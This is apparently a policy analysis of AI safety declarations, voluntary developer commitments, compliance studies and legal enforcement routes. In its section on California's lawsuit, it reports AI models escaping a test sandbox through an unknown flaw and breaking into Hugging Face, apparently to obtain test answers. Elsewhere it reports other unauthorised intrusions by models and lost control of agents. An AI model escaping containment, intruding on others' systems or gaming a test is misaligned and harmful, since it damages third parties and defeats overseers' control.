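The Paris Declaration of November 2026 gives this reading some support. In the Dutch government's copy, the signatories say that earlier efforts have laid the groundwork, and they name the Seoul commitments by companies and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. They also recognise that the network of institutes can help to make evaluation results comparable. They don't mention the New Delhi declaration or the statement from France's own summit of February 2025, so they seem to have passed over the years when safety was out of fashion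 and drawn on earlier work. But they don't mention Bletchley either, which counts somewhat against the view that the norm began there.

Diplomats routinely cite earlier texts, so the list is weak evidence by itself. The network's own record is stronger evidence, because its members kept meeting and agreed to continue their work on evaluation in 2025, when few leaders were talking about safety and well before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is hard to explain by political mood alone, unless the new name made the work acceptable.

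The lists of signatories are mixed evidence. Ten of the twenty countries in the September appeal had been at Bletchley. Norway and Finland, which launched the appeal, had not joined the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, and neither had Bahrain or Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris. So some of the support for safety is new, which could mean either that a norm is spreading or that the incidents frightened more people. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, but neither is on the published list of signatories for either 2026 text.

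The incidents had less effect on American diplomacy than on American testing policy. The White House continued to oppose global governance, though it accepted what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

A long period without a serious incident would help to distinguish between the two readings. If the governments that signed in 2026 kept paying for independent tests and asking for them in later texts during such a period, that would be good evidence of a lasting norm. So far, the evidence of a lasting norm is better among the officials who run the tests than among heads of government, whose interest in safety has largely risen and fallen with news coverage.

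## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Company pledges are easier to check than summit declarations, because the companies that sign them also train and release the models. Developers have made three main sets of pledges to governments: at the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Researchers have scored in detail how well companies kept the first set, and have counted how many companies in the second published what they had promised to publish. It is too early to assess the third.

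### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

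1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do
7. prioritise research on risks to society
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

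The scope clause of the July 2023 commitments, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models without the pledge applying to any of them. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), compares a new model with the same company's most advanced existing model. This closed the gap for companies behind the frontier, but the commitments about particular models still excluded those already on sale and any new model weaker than the company's best.

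The September text has no deadlines. The companies intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Some promises are worded so loosely that they are very hard to break. The companies promise to work with governments and academics "as appropriate", to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible, and they "commit generally" to things like protecting children. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in 2023 that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

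### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and to say what they would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

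The companies also promised to publish a safety framework explaining these commitments by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Seoul promise to stop is far more demanding than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop. Because the text is about frontier models, a company whose models are well behind the best could argue that it has nothing to report.

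### The accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signed document, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control and audit:

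1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) and keep it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

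The clause about hacking was clearly a response to recently disclosed incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the signatories had reported them, including four in which Anthropic's models got into third-party systems without authorisation. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

Fewer companies signed in 2026 than in 2023. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the accord's text, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing. Both had signed in 2023, and Microsoft later signed the Paris Declaration in November.

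| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, then 15, then 16 | 16, then 20 | 6 |
| Models covered | New models stronger than the company's previous best (September version) | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Dates | None | Safety framework by February 2025 | None at signing; first deadlines announced in December |
| Loosest wording | "commit generally", "as appropriate" | "as appropriate"; companies set their own thresholds | "robust" controls |
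| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation replaces it | Voluntary | "it may make sense to codify these steps" |

Trump said the accord would be "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), a phrase with no legal meaning. He signed the document alongside the executives instead of issuing it as an order. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that ignored the accord would break a promise to the president and the public, but that alone would not be a legal wrong. Trump also compared the accord to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), although the accord is voluntary and a constitution is normally a country's most binding document.

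The people involved seem to have understood the accord differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Still, developers may take a moral obligation to the president more seriously than most, because the government buys a lot of software. In October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's new AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Like the air pollution guidance, such a warning can put pressure on a company without creating a legal duty.

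### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of any of these pledges, scoring all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. The commitments don't say what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned word-for-word excerpts from the text into thirty yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven per commitment. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

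A company got one point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero if they didn't. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and model documentation available by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

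The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Those six leading companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain this gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July signers were already doing.

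Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, with Apple at zero.

The commitment on protecting model weights scored lowest, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider threat programme. The contrast with watermarking is partly an artefact of the scoring, which gave no automatic credit here to signatories that largely don't develop models and have few weights of their own to protect. Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero.

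### Does a public score measure conduct?

The study measures what companies published, but most of their promises were about what they would do. Only the commitment on public reporting clearly required them to publish their results, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero for security. It might have good reasons not to publish, because a detailed account of its defences could help an attacker. Companies that share information with a government may not be free to say so either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

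Zhang and colleagues give a possible example from China. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Some of the other ten may also have run tests, but outsiders can't tell which.

A public promise is supposed to give the public some assurance, and work that nobody outside the company can see doesn't provide it. If scorers gave credit for undisclosed work, every company could claim it. Wang and colleagues add that at least one company had published evidence for each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk.

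The reply is a good defense of the scoring rule, but the scores still don't measure conduct. A score of 17% on weight security means that companies published little proof of it, and their real security could be much better. Some separate evidence suggests that the overall pattern is real. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. Although they could have mentioned unpublished work, Heikkilä also found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

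Scores based on public information can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI scored highest, but Basu recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into outside systems. The scores only run to the end of 2024, so they weren't wrong about this, but a company's published documents are unlikely to reveal whether its executives listen to their own staff.

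### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework avoids most of this problem, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. Zhang and colleagues report that by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

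The pledge changed little for some of the twelve. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had one before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. This is probably the best evidence so far that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did, although the only change it shows is that they published a policy.

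Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law, so counts of published frameworks from 2026 onwards are weaker evidence that developers are keeping voluntary pledges.

### Late and missing safety reports

Several companies have released models without the safety report that critics expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it was keeping its commitments. Calling a release experimental is a weak excuse when the public can already use the model. But neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for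 such reports, so it is hard to show that the three-week delay was a breach.

OpenAI had a better defence when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The 2023 reporting commitment applies only to models more powerful overall than the company's previous best, and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. Critics could fairly answer that GPT-4.1 was a significant release and that a company shouldn't be the only judge of which models the commitment covers.

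xAI's record is worse. It met the Seoul deadline with a draft framework, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it described as the most intelligent model in the world, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors, publicly criticised the omission. An xAI adviser replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August. If the adviser was right, xAI did the testing on time and only the disclosure was late, but for six weeks the public had only the company's word that the testing had happened.

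### Promises that companies loosened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. The two companies in the earlier example faced such a problem when each had to decide whether to delay a risky model.

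METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, helped Anthropic develop the original policy. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that nobody decides to stop.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, and revising a promise openly is better than quietly ignoring it. But the company surely knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic dropped its promise as that situation came closer. It had also promised in the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't reduce. Anthropic itself sets the thresholds that determine whether the new policy breaks that promise.

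OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

Neither revision would lower a company's score in a study that compares its conduct with its current policy. Studies of compliance need to keep old versions of the policies, because otherwise companies can improve their record by promising less.

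### Are the cheap promises the ones companies keep?

The second prediction is that signatories follow a non-binding text mainly where compliance is a small burden or they already meant to do what it calls for. The next table sorts some of the promises by how much they burden companies. The ranking is partly guesswork, because companies don't publish that information. The figures for the Seoul promise come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues.

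| Promise | Probable cost | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | Very low; also good advertising | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Very low | 16 of 16 |
| Say what a model should not be used for | Low | 15 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low | 0 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | Low to moderate | 8 of 16, at least in part |
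| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Moderate | 12 of 20 |
| Red-team for every danger on the list | Moderate to high | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | Moderate to high | 2 of 16 |
| Run an insider threat programme | High | 1 of 16 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction well. The main exceptions are promises that companies neglected even though they were cheap to keep. A large company could easily pay for some public education about AI, and many technology companies already paid outsiders to find flaws in their ordinary software. Companies seem to need some reason to keep a promise besides its low cost. Reporting a model's capabilities, for example, helps to sell it.

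There is also decent evidence that companies committed to things they already intended to do. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the first commitments. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded the main standards group for labelling the origin of images and video, and six of the eight companies that make image or video models sit on its steering committee.

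The table favours the prediction more than it should, because expensive promises are often also awkward to document in public. A company can profit from describing its model's capabilities, but describing its insider threat programme might help an insider get around it. Public evidence would therefore probably favour the cheap promises even if companies kept both kinds equally well.

Companies have sometimes kept burdensome commitments. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, so it switched on the stronger protections that its policy required for that level. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the 2026 accord. The Seoul commitments include this kind of restraint, but OpenAI was also under heavy criticism for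 its models' break-ins and may have stopped for that reason alone.

On balance, the evidence moderately supports the prediction, with one amendment: companies keep promises that are useful to them more reliably than promises that are merely easy to keep. Apart from the rush of safety frameworks in February 2025, very little of the record separates the effect of the pledges from what the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody required the companies to report what they did differently because they had signed.

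### The first deadlines under the accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced the first dates for the accord's four layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each of the six companies has agreed to do.

By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

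By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance

These steps make the accord considerably more precise. It now specifies who will act, what they will do and by when, which the 2023 commitments did not. The wording about the board is weaker than the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its commitment. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

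None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies are keeping the accord. Most of the December steps also seem to require little extra effort. Rugaber and colleagues write that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. The external auditor is probably the largest change, but its value depends on how much the auditor can see and who learns the findings. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable and thought the accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

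If the prediction about promises that are easy to keep is right, all six companies will have a safety team and an auditor by about New Year, and most will have written standards by February. The harder test will come when an auditor finds that a control doesn't work shortly before a planned release. If a company then delayed the release and published the finding, that would be good evidence against the prediction, especially if its competitors went ahead with their releases.

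## How a voluntary pledge can become legally enforceable

Breaking a voluntary pledge is not illegal in itself, but a company can break the law while making the pledge or ignoring it. It might mislead its customers or investors, breach a contract that repeats the promise, or carelessly injure somebody. A legislature can also turn a company's own promises into legal duties by statute. The fourth prediction is that a pledge gains legal force only in ways like these.

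Suppose a developer promises on its website that an outside auditor will check its safety controls before every major release. The auditor then runs late, and the developer releases its new model without the audit. Whether breaking the promise has legal consequences depends on which laws apply.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

The most important real case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached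 one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two legal bases for the suit: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California also has a statute specifically on frontier AI, SB 53, but Bonta does not seem to rely on it. SB 53 does not appear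 in the complaint's title or in the list of alleged violations that Vinyas (2026) compiled from the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on OpenAI's public assurances. He writes that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He calls these statements misleading and says OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. In the introduction, he cites these everyday descriptions of how the company works rather than its promises at the White House or in Seoul.

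To win on deception, Bonta has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but he doesn't have to show that a particular user believed them and lost money. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so the court could still hold OpenAI responsible for attacks on other people's computers even if it found the company's assurances too vague to be misleading.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. But Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents. The court has not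 yet ruled on these claims.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the company and its foundation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations very differently. In a 2022 case about deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and those orders could matter more than the fine.

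Florida, Texas and eight other states had already sued OpenAI. Vinyas notes that most of these suits treat the rogue agents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. Some of the other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing or evaluating new models until third parties verify its safeguards. Such an order would require an outside check even if OpenAI had never promised one.

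Private groups are suing under the same California statute. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations bring claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which could be difficult for an advocacy group.

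### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can sue under it. To prove deception, the agency must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

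A first offence usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine, but breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

In the audit example, the agency's main difficulty would be showing that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing an AI system may well care whether anyone has audited it, but a casual user of a free chatbot has probably never heard of the audits. The agency would have an even harder time with a pledge made to a president at a ceremony, which is less like a sales claim. The wording also matters. Courts tend to dismiss phrases like "robust controls" as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on, but a promise of "an outside auditor before every major release" is specific enough to be false.

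The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, and it opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023. It does not appear to have sued a frontier developer over a broken safety pledge, and for now the states are much more active.

### Misleading investors

Companies also make promises to people who buy their shares. Under the main American anti-fraud rule for securities, the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. Shareholders can sue too, but they must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

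The standard is stricter for companies that are going public. If the registration document for a share offering contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Any specific claim about safety practices in Anthropic's offering documents now carries a legal risk that the same claim in a blog post did not.

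Statements about safety have led to large securities settlements. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010 and the company's share price fell heavily, shareholders claimed that Massey had misled them about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million. But if a developer skips an audit and its shares don't move when the news comes out, its shareholders have no loss to sue over. The Commission could still bring a case, since it doesn't need to prove a loss.

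In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms for false claims about their use of AI, and in 2025 shareholders sued Apple over its statements about when new AI features for Siri would be ready. Neither case was about safety. A developer can protect itself by warning investors that it may change its safety commitments, as long as it hasn't already decided to change them.

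### Contracts and government purchasing

A pledge on a developer's website, such as a promise to undergo an audit, is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the developer anything in return. But a customer can insist on writing the pledge into a purchase agreement. If the developer then skips the audit, the customer only needs to prove that the contract required it and that it didn't happen. The customer can claim for any loss and perhaps end the contract. People who aren't party to the contract usually can't sue, even if they would have benefited from the audit.

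The most powerful customer is the federal government. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while concealing a breach of an important term can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each bill. Employees who know about the breach can bring the case themselves and keep part of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million after a former employee accused it of misrepresenting its cybersecurity.

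No such case against a frontier developer over a safety promise seems to have become public. But contracts are probably the easiest way to give the White House Accord legal force, because they would need no new statute. If federal agencies copied the Accord's audit clause into their contracts, a signatory that skipped an audit could lose money and customers.

### Negligence

Someone harmed by a model can sue the developer for negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A pledge is only evidence in such a case. If the company promised audits, for example, a jury may infer it knew that a careful developer would have them. The company can reply that it promised more than reasonable care requires, and courts generally accept that a firm's internal rules don't by themselves set the legal standard.

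Causation is often harder to prove. Suppose criminals use the unaudited model to steal a hospital's records, and the company's misconfigured monitoring system misses them. The skipped audit is damaging evidence if the auditor would have tested that system. But if the auditor would only have checked whether the company had a monitoring policy, the theft would probably have happened anyway.

Florida's ten counts against OpenAI and its CEO include negligence, gross negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Plaintiffs have therefore already brought such claims against an AI developer, though mainly over harm to chatbot users. David Sacks has argued that security laws will punish companies that neglect these problems, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary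 AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after the damage. Their objection is strong for negligence but weaker for deception, because a regulator can act on a misleading claim before anyone gets hurt.

### Statutes that turn promises into duties

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights. They must follow the framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

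This makes the Seoul promise of a safety framework much stronger. Failing to follow the framework is itself the violation, so the state doesn't have to find a misled customer or an injured person. But the company still writes most of the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The first public dispute came within weeks, when a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk without applying the safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own wording,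 and such disputes are likely to be common under a law of this kind. California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 so far.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside this duty because an incident must kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm to count, and because the law excludes the type of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

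The reporting gap doesn't fully explain why Bonta left SB 53 out, because OpenAI also had a duty to follow its published framework. Perhaps the internal policies he accuses OpenAI of ignoring were not in that framework, or the framework was too vague to support a clear case. He may also have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it lets him ask for profits as well as penalties.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature passed.

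The European Union starts with legal duties rather than voluntary pledges. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document those models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

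A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced a fine by early December.

### The skipped audit under each law

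The legal result depends as much on what the company says about the audit as on the audit itself. In the first column below, the company says nothing; in the second, it claims the audit took place; and in the third, it publicly withdrew the promise in May, a month before the release.

| Route | Says nothing | Claims the audit happened | Withdrew the promise in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Possible case, if customers cared about audits | Strong case | Little or none |
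| Securities fraud | Weak, unless the omission misled investors | Strong, if the claim was material and the company knew it was false | Little or none |
| Contract with an audit clause | Breach | Breach, and perhaps a false claim if the customer is the US government | Still a breach, unless the customer agreed |
| Negligence | Nothing unless someone suffers harm; then useful evidence | The same, with worse evidence against the company | The duty of care remains, with weaker evidence |
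| SB 53, if the framework promised the audit | Violation | Probably two violations | None, if the company published the change and its reasons |
| EU AI Act | Possible fine if its risk assessment was inadequate | Possible fine, including for misleading the Commission | The same duties as before |

Signatories to the European code agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a similar model has already proved safe or no qualified evaluator is available. A signatory that withdrew its own audit pledge would still have to satisfy the code or find another way to comply.

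California has also begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two statutes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a state register by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. This should make it harder for a company to keep an audit promise by hiring an unqualified auditor.

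In every row, the duty comes from a contract or some law other than the pledge. The prediction therefore holds up well for legal force, but it fails if "force" includes any influence on conduct, because several companies rushed to publish safety frameworks before the Seoul deadline although no American statute then required them.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

The last column of the table supports an objection. If a company can be sued over a promise but not over silence, its lawyers will tell it to promise less. The public then loses a commitment that the company might have kept voluntarily.

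Some of the timing is consistent with the idea that legal risk leads companies to weaken their pledges. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, almost eight weeks after California's SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework. But Anthropic blamed competition, and OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Companies evidently have reasons to weaken or drop burdensome promises even when the legal risk is small.

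Some evidence also counts against the objection. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, when OpenAI was already facing a state lawsuit and several investigations. They accepted dates for its first steps in December, less than three weeks after California sued. Legal risk did not stop them from making new, fairly specific promises, though it may have led to softer wording, such as the "aim" to convene a board committee.

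Online privacy offers a comparison. Around 2000, the Federal Trade Commission began to sue websites that broke their privacy policies, so a site with no policy was in some ways legally safer than one with a careful policy. California responded with a 2003 statute that required commercial sites to post a policy and follow it. SB 53 works in much the same way, since a large developer can't avoid liability by not publishing a framework. The developer can still write a vague one, which is why minimum standards like those in the EU matter.

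The objection therefore holds against laws that punish only false statements, but it is much weaker against liability for harm. A developer whose agents break into a hospital can face a negligence or nuisance claim regardless of what it promised. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, so the remaining provisions are more exposed to the objection.

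### What Congress might make mandatory

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it also sets a federal floor on AI legislation, meaning a national minimum that states could exceed.
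- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
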